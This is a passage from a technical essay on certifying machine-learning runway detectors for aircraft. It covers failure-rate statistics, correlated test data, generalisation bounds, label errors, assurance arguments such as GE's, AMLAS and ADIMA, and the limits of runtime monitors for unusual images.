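Aviation safety requirements usually limit failures per flight hour, such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but an image test measures failures per image. EASA outlines nine steps for linking the two. The applicant describes the model's inputs and outputs, lists its failure modes, chooses metrics that reflect them and works out how to convert those metrics into failure probabilities. The applicant then sets a margin for the difference between development and operation, and recalculates the probabilities with that margin. The remaining steps are to analyse how processing after the model changes the probabilities, study where in the ODD errors cluster, and derive the safety requirements.

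These steps don't include a formula for converting an error rate per image into a failure rate per flight hour, and the conversion depends heavily on how the errors are spread over time. For example, a detector might draw a wrong box in 1 image in 100,000, with 200 images per approach and one approach every two flight hours. The software that uses the boxes might react to every wrong box, or only to ten in a row.

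| How wrong boxes occur | What misleads the aircraft | Failures per approach | Failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Any wrong box | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Independently | Ten in a row | About 2 in 10⁴⁸ | About 1 in 10⁴⁸ |
| In runs of 20 | Ten in a row | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The tiny figure in the second row comes from multiplying probabilities as if errors on different images were independent, but real errors tend to occur on consecutive images. It is safer to count failures per approach, after all the processing, and multiply by the number of approaches per flight hour.

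Failure rates measured separately for a system and its backup don't show how often both fail together. If two cameras each fail on 1 approach in 1,000, both fail on 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each camera's failures coincide with the other's, both fail on 1 in 10,000. EASA therefore tells applicants to check that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors.

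Durand and colleagues set their requirement per approach, but their simulated estimate of 0.58% is the chance of failure at a single random combination of distance and descent angle. A detector that failed briefly during every approach could have the same failure rate. It would meet the requirement only if the rest of the system could compensate for those brief failures.

### Why 20,000 images can be worth 199

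The zero-failure calculation also assumes independent tests, which successive video frames are not. The correlation ρ describes how strongly results from the same approach go together. At 0, one frame's result gives no information about another's, and at 1, all frames from an approach succeed or fail together. With N images in total and m from each approach, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average is

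N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 100 approaches with 200 frames each and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same approach, the effective sample size is 20,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 199. Each approach is therefore equivalent to about two independent images. Doubling the frame rate would add 20,000 images but raise the effective sample size only from 199.0 to 199.5. Flying another 100 approaches would double the effective sample size.

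If the system succeeded on all 20,000 images, counting them as 199 independent images would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. Treating all 20,000 as independent would wrongly give 0.015%. The 1.5% limit is still approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average, and without failures the team can't measure how failures are correlated. The simplest solution is to count approaches instead of images. If 100 approaches had no failures, the upper limit would be about 3% of approaches.

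Approaches to the same airport can also be correlated, because they share its markings, lighting and surroundings. If 20 of the 100 approaches went to each of five airports, and the correlation within an airport were 0.2, the 100 would give about as much information as 21 independent approaches.

### What the split between training and test data can support

Correlation among the test data makes the result less precise, and correlation between the test and training data makes it too optimistic. The right way to split the data depends on what the applicant wants to claim.

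| Unit kept entirely on one side of the split | What the test result can support |
|---|---|
| Single frame | Very little, because near-copies may be in the training data |
| Flight | Performance on further flights to the same airports |
| Airport | Performance at airports that the model has not seen |

Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, set the goal that acceptable performance on the test dataset should imply acceptable performance in operation. They require at least that the test images come from separate flights, and they would prefer an independent party to collect them.

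Durand and colleagues, also from Xwing, don't divide any landing sequence between training and test data, and they propose that a certification team control access to the test images. But they deliberately train on the runways of all 65 airports that the airline serves, which they call "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable for an aircraft that flies only to those airports, as long as the applicant doesn't use the result to support landings elsewhere. If each of the nine test flights ended in one recorded landing, at least 56 of the 65 airports went untested.

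The number of test airports matters more than the number of images when the claim is about new airports. If the detector worked perfectly at eight randomly chosen airports, it could still make errors at up to 31% of all airports.

### What generalisation bounds add

Under EASA's objective LM-04, the applicant should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 the applicant should verify them with the test dataset. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. The bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the possible training datasets.

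One of EASA's examples is

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training images, δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 124 million images, and large neural networks have a much higher d than 1,000.

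EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, but thinks sharper ones may become available. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) makes progress by dividing the possible inputs into 200 regions and calculating the bound from the training error and the number of training images in each region. It applies this method to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

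In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different method, which gives an upper limit on a network's error. They split the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, a simple classifier finds the training images that the network represents most similarly, and picks their most common label. They then measure how often this classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with one trained on all five parts. The sum of the three rates, plus allowances for chance, is the upper limit for the network trained on all the data.

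| Network and dataset | Measured error | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Göring and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | Göring and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet | 15.6% | 30.3% | Than and Phan |
| VGG13 on ImageNet | 30.1% | 44.9% | Than and Phan |

These limits are guaranteed for unmodified networks, which earlier methods rarely achieved. But they are far too loose for a requirement of 1 in 10,000, and they apply to image classification, not to drawing a box around a runway.

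Than and Phan's limit is also a poor guide to which network is better. For a given set of regions, its formula adds the same amount to every network's training error, which is 36.7 percentage points with the simplest regions. A vision transformer with a measured error of 20.3% gets a lower limit (40.1%) than a RegNet model with a measured error of 11.8% (42.2%), because the transformer fitted its training data more closely.

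An ordinary test gives a much tighter limit on the error rate than the generalisation bound does. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 labelled test images, and an error of 4.3% on them gives a 95% upper limit of less than 4.7%, compared with 12.4% from the bound. EASA notes that an applicant with a large test dataset can use testing to get bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity. Both kinds of limit assume that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in operation. An applicant with enough such images for testing gains little from the generalisation bound.

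The MLEAP project reached a similar view from its trials on aviation examples. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

If the applicant uses a bound, EASA expects that bound to set the margin in the safety assessment. For the CIFAR-10 network, this would mean planning for an error of 12.4%, nearly three times the measured error. If the margin is too large to accept, EASA suggests constraining the learning process to get a stronger bound, or changing the system around the model.

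### Wrong labels set a floor

A perfect detector will appear to fail wherever the label is wrong. If 50 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels, its measured failure rate is 0.5%. A detector that really fails on 0.1% of images would have a measured failure rate of about 0.6%, and the team could find the true rate by subtraction only if it knew the label error rate precisely.

Checking the apparent failures by hand finds most of the correct detections that were counted as failures because the label was wrong. But it misses a worse problem, where the detector makes the same error as the labels. If annotators mistook a taxiway for the runway in both the training and the test images, the detector may have learned the same mistake. Its box then matches the label and counts as a success, so a team that rechecks only the failures will never find the error. The team's corrections can only raise the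 detector's measured performance.

The team therefore also needs to recheck a random sample of the successes. By the same zero-failure calculation, if 300 rechecked successes contain no hidden failures, up to 1% of all the successes could still be wrong. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 rechecks with no hidden failures. At Xwing, outside companies label the runway images in batches, and the team checks a random sample of each batch. The size of that sample limits how low a failure rate the test can support.

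The people who recheck the labels should not be the original annotators, who might repeat their mistakes. For runways, the team could also compare the labels with positions calculated from the aircraft's navigation data, although a misaligned camera would shift all the calculated positions in the same direction.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

A sample can also be used to estimate how much of operation it does not cover. Suppose experts sort 1,000 randomly chosen approaches into condition types, such as "night, light rain, worn markings", and 12 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of operation that belongs to unseen types is the number of types seen once divided by the sample size, here 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

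If we set aside one of the 1,000 approaches at random, there is a 12 in 1,000 chance that it is the only one of its type, in which case the other 999 include no example of that type. The next approach in operation should have about the same chance of being a type that the 1,000 don't include.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The approaches are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future operation. If ten approaches took place on the only snowy day, snow appears ten times and doesn't count as a type seen once. Counting the types that occurred on only one day would reveal how thin the evidence is.
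- The team fixes the types before looking at the data. With only two types, day and night, the estimate would probably be zero. With types so detailed that every approach is unique, it would be 100%.
- The experts recognise a new type when they see one, and their form lets them record it.

Chance matters too, since another sample of 1,000 could easily contain 7 or 18 such types instead of 12.

The estimate doesn't identify the missing types or show how the detector would perform in them. If the detector failed in all of them, they would add 1.2 percentage points to its failure rate, 120 times the 1 in 10,000 that Durand and colleagues allow. The missing types matter most when a team has assembled the test dataset condition by condition. A zero-failure limit from a random sample already accounts for unseen types, because any approach in the sample could have been one of them.

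### When operation changes after the test

All these calculations assume that future approaches resemble the sample. An airline might complete 2,995 approaches without a detector failure and then open new routes that account for 10% of its landings. If the detector fails on 5% of approaches there, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the limit that the test supported. Abrecht and colleagues note that the images can also change at the same places, for example as a sensor ages.

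A model can be less accurate on a new test set even when the set is collected in much the same way as the original. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set.

In 2026, Göring and colleagues used the same test set to evaluate a nearest-neighbour classifier built on image representations from DINOv2, a large pretrained model. The error was 20.9% on the original ImageNet images and 37.5% on ImageNet-V2. Part of the increase is probably due to ImageNet-V2's smaller size, which left the classifier with only about 8 reference images per class instead of 40.

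Göring and colleagues say that their guarantee extends to such a shift. But they used labelled ImageNet-V2 images to calculate a new limit, 43.0%. The 23.1% limit from the original images would have been far too low for the new ones. An applicant would also need labelled images from the new conditions to calculate a new limit.

To measure how a new airport affects a runway detector, a team could test the same detector at familiar and unfamiliar airports in similar weather and light. Neither the performance drop on real footage in *YOLO-RWY* nor the poor night results of GE's afternoon network isolates this effect.

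### Reweighting and its limits

If only the proportions of known conditions change, the applicant can correct for this by weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of operation, as with the day and night images earlier. Durand and colleagues recommend including rare corner cases and weighting them by how likely they are in operation.

Weighting changes the average but doesn't add evidence about rare conditions. The table shows a test of 3,000 independent approaches with no failures. Each limit has 98.3% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 95% confidence.

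| Condition | Share of operation | Test approaches | Upper limit on failure rate | Contribution to overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no snow | 90% | 2,000 | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| Night, no snow | 8% | 900 | 0.45% | 0.04% |
| Snow on the ground | 2% | 100 | 4.0% | 0.08% |

The overall limit is 0.30%. Snow makes up 2% of operation but contributes more than a quarter of the limit, because the test set includes so few approaches in snow.

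Without any approaches in snow, the team would have no failure rate to weight for that condition. The only limit that the data would support for snow is 100%, which would raise the overall limit to 2.2%. Some analysts would instead drop snow and rescale the weights of the other two conditions to total 100%. That gives a limit of about 0.2%, but it assumes that the detector works as well in snow as it does in the other conditions.

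Than and Phan's general bound is similarly conservative about gaps in the data. It includes the worst average error among the regions without samples. This error can't be calculated from the data, so the computable version uses the largest possible error instead. For a landing aid, the applicant could collect approaches in snow or exclude snow from the operating conditions, but only if it knows that snow is missing from the data.

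## How is the completeness argument built, and where can it fail?

By this point the applicant has a list of operating conditions, a count of test images and a set of failure rates. An assurance argument gives the reasons to accept them as enough. Its author states a claim, lists premises that would together justify it, and breaks those premises down until each is supported by something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a meeting record. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of these steps.

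### GE's premises

Paul and colleagues at GE make one argument for each of the Overarching Properties. They adapted the arguments from an earlier report for the FAA, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), which explains the premises one by one. In that report's example, neural networks estimate the condition of a backup battery that keeps the flight recorder running when an aircraft loses normal power. GE calls the test dataset "qualification data".

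| Property | Premises in the 2023 version, in short |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements address everything the stakeholders need. Someone can verify them. The development data contain no malicious or wrong examples. The design deals with unusual inputs. |
| Correctness | The model learned from the intended data. The qualification data are a fair stand-in for the foreseeable operating conditions. The component meets its requirements (two premises). It handles unusual inputs correctly. |
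| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure that could do harm. The requirements mitigate each of them. |

These premises do not include the claim that the list of operating conditions is complete. GE's argument starts from the record of conditions that the Overarching Properties require. The second premise for Correctness is that the test dataset covers these conditions. For the battery, GE proposed, as evidence, that a reviewer would check whether the data adequately represent the conditions.

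That reviewer would have had a hard time, because the data came from four batteries on a NASA test bench. The network that estimates long-term wear was trained on three of them, which left one for testing. This probably explains much of the trouble with representative data that Daw and Holloway mention in their summary of the battery trials.

The Innocuity argument works by contradiction. If the safety assessment identifies every harmful failure, the requirements address each one, and the component meets its requirements, then no part of the network can do unacceptable harm. Engineers therefore don't have to work out what each part does. But the argument also depends on Correctness, so a team that hasn't shown Correctness can't rely on it.

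The 2026 version, for the runway alignment system, allows another part of the aircraft to mitigate a failure instead. GE made this change because a network can give a wrong answer on an ordinary image that it never saw in training, and nothing inside the network reveals the mistake. The comparison between three cameras is meant to catch such mistakes. To claim Innocuity for the network, it is enough for suitable requirements on the rest of the aircraft to exist. Someone else verifies separately that the aircraft meets them.

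A list of failures can also be incomplete, and GE concedes in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove. GE lists the network's failures by cause, such as subtly distorted images, and there is no natural point at which such a list ends. Engineers can make the task easier by listing wrong outputs instead. A runway detector can draw no box, a badly fitting box, or a box around something that isn't the selected runway. A check that catches the third kind of error will work whether the cause was snow, glare or something nobody has identified.

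### The data stage of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues cover data in more detail. In AMLAS, their method from the University of York, a team builds a safety case in stages, one of which deals only with the datasets. The team writes data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and justifies them in writing. It then assembles three datasets: development data, internal test data for the developers, and verification data that the developers don't see. After checking these against the requirements, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern.

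The pattern divides the claim that the data are sufficient into two parts: that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and that the datasets meet those requirements. This division is useful because the two parts need very different evidence. A program can check whether the dataset contains 50 approaches in light rain at dusk, but whether the requirements should also have mentioned snow has to be argued in the written justification, which depends on the judgement of the people who wrote it.

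The justification can also go out of date when conditions change after deployment. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, which discusses AMLAS, gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes that can affect a learned component and lead to accidents.

### An argument for the runway detector

The table gives one possible argument for the runway detector, combining GE's premises with the AMLAS data stage and the methods from earlier sections. Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that the ODD is complete, and premises 5 to 9 support the claim that the test dataset covers the ODD.

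| Premise | Evidence | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People with the relevant knowledge have reviewed the list | Every suggestion from pilots, airport staff and outside engineers, with the decision on each | All the pilots fly in southern Europe |
| 2. The list includes everything known to affect the light on its way to the sensor | A parameter, or a reason for leaving it out, for each influence from sun to lens | De-icing fluid leaves a film on the windscreen |
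| 3. People who did not write the list find nothing new in recordings | Their labels, including "none of these", and the number of additions per airport | The last airports closely resemble the first |
| 4. Something prevents use of the system in every excluded condition | A named source for each, such as runway reports for snow, and tests of the response | Snow has fallen since the last report |
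| 5. The intervals and the number of approaches per cell suit the risk | A document written before anyone counted the images, with tests inside the widest intervals | Errors change sharply within one interval |
| 6. Every cell has enough approaches or a sound reason for its removal | The counts, and the reason for each removal | A "physically impossible" combination turns up in flight records |
| 7. The images match what the aircraft's camera would produce | Real approaches through the final camera and processing; paired comparisons for simulated images | The simulator draws wet tarmac badly |
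| 8. The labels are right | Independent rechecks of failures and of a random sample of successes | Training and test labels share a mistake |
| 9. The developers have not used these images | Access records, and whole airports kept on one side of the split | An engineer tuned the model after seeing test results |

After working on the runway alignment system, GE added to Premise 7 that images must be processed the same way before they reach the network in development, qualification and flight. The network in that system receives heavily reduced images, and if the processing differs, a property that engineers verified on the test images may not hold in flight.

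Premises 5 to 9 can come close to establishing their claim because they refer to a finite list. But the first four could all be true while the list still lacked a condition, so concluding from them that the list is complete is a judgement.

It would be more accurate for an applicant to claim only that three separate searches have stopped finding conditions that change the detector's output, and to name the airports, seasons and people involved. A reviewer can check that claim and see, for example, that nobody searched in northern Norway. The applicant would then need a separate argument about conditions the searches missed, using a check on wrong outputs.

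### Why GE keeps two sets of data apart

GE distinguishes development, which includes all training and tuning, from qualification, which judges the finished component for certification. The two activities must not share data. If developers know the qualification data, they may produce a model that does well only on those images. GE also warns that exposure to the development data could bias the qualification team towards passing or failing the model.

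Paul and colleagues add in a footnote that tuning a model to the qualification data would do no harm if those data captured the operating conditions completely, because the model would then be tuned to everything it could meet. But where conditions vary continuously, the data "can only be sufficiently representative". For example, there are infinitely many sun heights between 10° and 11°, and a dataset can contain only some of them.

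They don't define "sufficiently", and they list how to test representativeness efficiently in complex operating spaces as an open question. Yet they believe that verifying the model and its final implementation against the qualification data will be enough to identify any shortcomings. The footnote gives a good reason to doubt this, because a shortcoming that appears only between the sampled conditions, or in a condition missing from both datasets, would go unnoticed.

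Two datasets can be kept separate and still be alike. GE acknowledges that both must relate statistically to the same operating conditions and therefore to each other. If both are collected from the same list of conditions and that list omits snow, both will lack snow. Having different people collect the data in different places helps more, as happened, perhaps without much planning, in a study of lamps.

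### The green lamp that looked blue

Luettig and colleagues' case study is ADIMA, a system that identifies the lamp in a socket from its electrical behaviour, without a camera. The team measured 20 LEDs in each of four colours, 20 times per LED, and trained two small networks on the resulting 1,600 curves of voltage against current.

The first network, a classifier, identifies the colour. The second, an autoencoder, compresses each curve to two numbers and rebuilds the curve from them. It does this accurately for curves like those in training, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt curve suggests that something else is in the socket.

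The classifier scored perfectly on the training and validation data, but this is limited evidence because the team drew both sets at random from the same 1,600 curves. Curves from the same lamp probably ended up in both sets, much as neighbouring frames from one approach could. Even if all 20 green lamps had been new to the network, 20 successes would only support a failure rate below 14% for green lamps of that type.

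The classifier failed on every input that wasn't a lamp, assigning an LED colour to motors and empty sockets, mostly with 100% confidence. The autoencoder's typical error for an unknown device was more than 1,000 times its error for an intact lamp, so it detected these inputs easily, and the two networks together seemed sufficient.

The team then measured more lamps at higher temperatures and with different cable lengths. One green lamp turned out to be of a different type, and its curve resembled that of a blue lamp. The classifier misclassified it as blue, and the autoencoder raised no alarm. The autoencoder worked as intended, because it was designed to flag curves unlike any in the training data, and this one resembled hundreds of training curves from blue lamps.

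All the original lamps of each colour were of the same type and make, so more measurements of them could not have shown that the type mattered. If the ODD doesn't list the type of lamp, the new lamp is a novelty in EASA's sense. In cabin lighting, mistaking green for blue is only a nuisance. A runway detector makes the same kind of error when it draws a box around a stretch of motorway that looks just like a runway. A filter for unusual images would let that image through.

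In the same tests, the classifier misclassified some yellow lamps when they were hot, although the autoencoder's error hardly changed with temperature. The classifier can therefore be wrong even when the anomaly detector raises no alarm. The temperature tests were planned around one lamp per colour, which is too few to tell how common the problem is.

Three people divided the data collection. One gathered the training and validation data, another the unusual inputs such as motors, and a third the temperature and cable measurements. The odd green lamp was in the third person's data. This is a good argument for GE's separation of data, as long as the separation extends to who buys the lamps or chooses the airports.

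### The doubts the ADIMA team could not remove

Luettig and colleagues wrote an assurance argument for the emergency-lighting version, which is at level A, and used defeaters to mark the steps they could not support. Three of these defeaters concern completeness.

The first problem is that nobody knows how to validate the ODD. The team made what it calls an exhaustive analysis of the factors that affect the curve, so that a reviewer could judge the list, but it remained unclear which parameters and methods of analysis would be enough. Devices outside the ODD raised a similar problem, because developers have to identify the possible devices before they can test them, and no guidelines exist for identifying them.

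Physics helps an engineer name most of what changes the voltage across an LED at a given current, such as temperature, age, wiring and manufacturing differences. The list is harder to complete for a picture of a runway, which also depends on the weather, the season, the surroundings and recent changes to the tarmac. It also varies with the type of sensor. Luettig and colleagues note that the difficult cases for a colour camera differ from those for an infrared one, so a team can't simply copy a list from another product.

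The second defeater is that the data may not be representative. Rare cases are hard to define when several parameters vary at once, and data for them are hard to find. For ADIMA, an engineer could reduce this doubt by ordering lamps from ten manufacturers and heating them in an oven. A team that needs images of a snow-covered runway in low sun has to wait for those conditions and photograph many airports, because each one looks different.

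The third is the lack of coverage metrics, meaning numbers that show when there are enough test data. This is striking because ADIMA's inputs are so simple. The team found that a single parameter could describe the curves of all four colours, so in principle one could place the lamps along a line and look for gaps. But the team still had no accepted rule for how many measurements were enough. Engineers have no such line for images, and the substitutes (cells, distances between features, active neurons) all depend on choices that have to be justified.

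Aviation already has rules for how much testing is enough for other uncertain systems. Luettig and colleagues describe the European rules for landing in poor visibility, where one route to approval requires at least 46 successful approaches, with tests at three ground stations and over a range of aircraft weights and wind speeds. If none fail, 46 independent approaches support a success rate of about 95% with 90% confidence. Luettig and colleagues would like similar guidance for machine learning. This would help, but a required number of approaches is meaningful only once people agree on what has to vary between them, and for a radio landing system that list is short and well known.

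The team found the same gaps when it worked through EASA's objectives. The uncovered objectives included DA-03 on the ODD parameters, DM-08 on the datasets and LM-16 on the completeness of verification. The team concluded that DM-08 and LM-16 don't apply to the cabin lighting, which is at level D, so an applicant could avoid some of these doubts by starting with a less critical product.

### Three aviation systems compared

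*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three publicly available aviation systems. The strategies shared some features but differed with the technology. The middle column of the table follows the summary by Daw and Holloway, who took part in the study. The last column adds where a missing condition could go unnoticed.

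| System | Main support for the argument | Where an omission could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Camera guidance for landing | Quality of the training data, performance measures, detection of unusual inputs | In the list of conditions behind the images |
| Collision avoidance, with a network that imitates a validated table | Formal verification and a safety net in operation | In the assumptions behind the table |
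| Engine monitoring, with a model that includes physical laws | Evidence about the model's behaviour and about transfer learning (reusing what a model learned elsewhere) | In differences between the real engine and its digital twin, a computer model of it |

The collision-avoidance argument is the strongest on coverage, because engineers can check the network against the table, but it is no stronger than the others on the completeness of the ODD. If the table is based on the assumption that pilots react instantly, a network that reproduces it perfectly will have the same flaw.

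For the engine, physics rules out some wrong answers even in conditions without data, such as a predicted temperature that would violate conservation of energy. Constraints of this kind help least with the landing camera. Geometry limits where a runway can appear in the picture, but no physical law makes a runway look different from a wide, straight road. The camera's completeness argument therefore relies on data more than the others do, and the lamp study found the data part of the argument the hardest to support.

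### Do structured arguments expose doubt or hide it?

Späth and colleagues think arguments give applicants and authorities something concrete to discuss while standards are immature. An authority could also compare how different applicants handle similar technology. Suppose one company excludes whole airports from its training data and another excludes only individual flights. If both write down premise 9, the authority can easily see the difference. The study doesn't test this benefit, because one team wrote all three arguments, each about a different technology.

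One objection is that the Overarching Properties are too vague to be useful. Delseny and colleagues wrote in their 2021 white paper on certified systems that the properties are by construction too abstract to be an actionable and complete means of compliance, and that applicants must refine them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the properties fit technologies that existing standards don't cover. They list 14 case studies and say projects are using the properties successfully.

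The two sides agree on more than this suggests, since every case study consists of such a refinement. Whether the case studies succeeded depends on what counts as success. Five involved machine learning; Daw was an author of four of those, and the fifth was the backup battery. Neither the battery argument nor ADIMA's was complete, but Daw and Holloway reasonably count both as useful because they revealed gaps. This shows that the method is good at finding problems, but not yet that an applicant can use it to get a camera approved.

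Confirmation bias is a more serious worry. People who set out to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a neat diagram can make weak evidence persuasive. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for this and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Critics can cite the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

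A team that believes in its list of runway conditions could likewise stop searching as soon as two airports in a row add nothing.

Supporters answer that defeaters guard against this because they make the author write down reasons for doubt. Daw and Holloway want reviewers and authorities to look for defeaters too. ADIMA shows that this can work, but it was written by university researchers, who had little to lose by publishing a gap. An applicant with a delivery date has a strong incentive to record only the defeaters it can remove. The search should therefore be assigned to people who gain nothing from approval, and the authority should see every defeater they raise, including those the applicant rejected.

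A checklist also has this problem, because a biased team can tick "experts have reviewed the ODD" as easily as it can put the same words in an argument diagram. With an argument, though, a reviewer can at least ask why that review should justify the claim. The working group behind the Overarching Properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write fixed criteria for them, but gave up after case studies showed that the approach was deficient. Wasson and Holloway (2022) later wrote an introduction to constructing and assessing arguments instead.

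Arguments take more work to assess than compliance with an established standard, where the applicant and the authority already agree on the objectives and discuss only how to meet them. With an argument, the applicant must also justify the objectives, and the authority may not accept them.

Software might reduce the work of building assurance cases. GE plans to generate parts of them automatically from a database of requirements, arguments and evidence, and it already uses red in its diagrams to mark claims that lack evidence. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jockel, Klas and Gross, 2023) demonstrates tools for assurance cases, using test data quality as its example. Daw and Holloway call automation premature until people agree on what counts as sufficient reasoning.

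They are right about the premises that matter most here. A program can save time by reporting that premise 1 has no review attached. Once someone attaches a review, the program can't check whether any of the reviewers had ever landed on snow.

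## Can monitoring in operation make up for conditions that were missed?

No applicant can show that a list of operating conditions is complete. A runtime monitor might catch the missing conditions in flight, because it checks a learned component while it works and rejects inputs or outputs that look unsafe. If the monitor rejects every picture of a snow-covered runway, and the aircraft can land safely without the camera, the applicant no longer has to show that the detector works in snow.

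The applicant has to show instead that the monitor catches the unsuitable inputs and that rejecting them is safe. Suppose 2% of approaches end at a snow-covered runway, the detector fails on all of them, and the system is allowed to fail on at most 1 approach in 10,000. The monitor must then catch at least 99.5% of the snowy approaches, even if nothing else goes wrong. Supporting that figure takes 598 snowy approaches without a miss, by the zero-failure calculation. A team therefore still needs pictures of snow to test the monitor, even if it chose to rely on one because it had none.

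Whether it is safe to reject the camera's images depends on who is on board and what the aircraft is doing. A private pilot who loses camera guidance on a clear day can look out of the window and land by hand. If the camera is the backup for an incapacitated pilot, rejecting its images may remove the last means of landing. Rejections also tend to cluster, because a low sun that dazzles one aircraft's camera will dazzle the next aircraft's too.

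EASA expects applicants to detect inputs outside the ODD and to keep the aircraft safe when conditions fall outside the operational domain, with alerts and procedures for the crew. Extra safeguards of this kind may compensate for partly met learning assurance objectives, including those on the ODD and the datasets, so an applicant with too few images of rain could rely on them. They are not meant to compensate for gaps in the description of the system, which includes the operational domain, so they could not make up for a failure to work out where the aircraft would fly.

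### Three things a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what they look for:

- An ODD monitor compares measured values with the listed ranges. For a runway camera, it could take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for pictures unlike those in training, such as one that is far brighter.
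- An error predictor looks for signs that this particular model is wrong, such as unusual values in its last layer. (The study calls this "out-of-model-scope" monitoring.)

The rules in an ODD monitor are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. However, the aircraft needs a sensor for each parameter the rules check, and no onboard sensor measures wear on runway markings.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers often confuse unusual pictures with pictures that the model gets wrong. A detector may correctly find a runway under an odd orange sky, because the edges and markings look the same as usual, but draw its box around a taxiway on an ordinary afternoon. An out-of-distribution monitor would reject the first picture and accept the second.

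It is also unclear how different an image must be to count as "unusual". In one example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening small photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier still labelled more than 80% of them correctly. The researchers recommend judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they detect. In their experiments with 27 sets of unusual images, two networks and six monitors, the monitor that was best at detecting unusual images was not reliably the best at detecting errors.

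### The comparison on runway images

The April 2026 study tried one monitor of each kind on the same detector. It trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped the label by less than 70%.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the original cone, using the exact values stored with each image. The out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The error predictor recorded the last-layer values for each correct detection in training, grouped them, and drew the tightest boundary around each group. It then rejected any detection whose values lay outside every boundary.

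The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last column follows from the others.

| Monitors used | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Error predictor | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

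The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors, or 41%. The system was wrong on accepted images almost as often as it was without monitoring. The error predictor alone achieved nearly the same error rate with a quarter of the rejections.

The study concludes that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, and three unrelated monitors catching errors at that rate would together catch about half.

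Some of the correct answers that the ODD monitor rejected were for images outside the cone, where an applicant would make no claim about the detector, so rejecting them was appropriate. But the detector was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the cone and 19.6% of those inside, so the edge of the cone is a poor guide to where this detector fails. The study also treats missing boxes and wrong boxes as equal errors, although a wrong box is far more dangerous for a landing aid.

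A second test used altered copies of the same images. The ODD monitor could not detect the alterations because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The table shows four of the fifteen cases.

| Alteration | Images with errors | Errors caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Images it rejected | Errors caught by error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
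| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected nearly all the images with heavy fog, although the detector was right on 71% of them. More worryingly, the blur almost doubled the number of errors without making the monitor reject any more images, presumably because all four measured properties stayed within their usual ranges. A greasy windscreen could have a similar effect.

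The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones probably exist. The study concludes that the system is unsuitable for safety-critical use because it would reject too many images.

### When a lookup table can carry the safety claim

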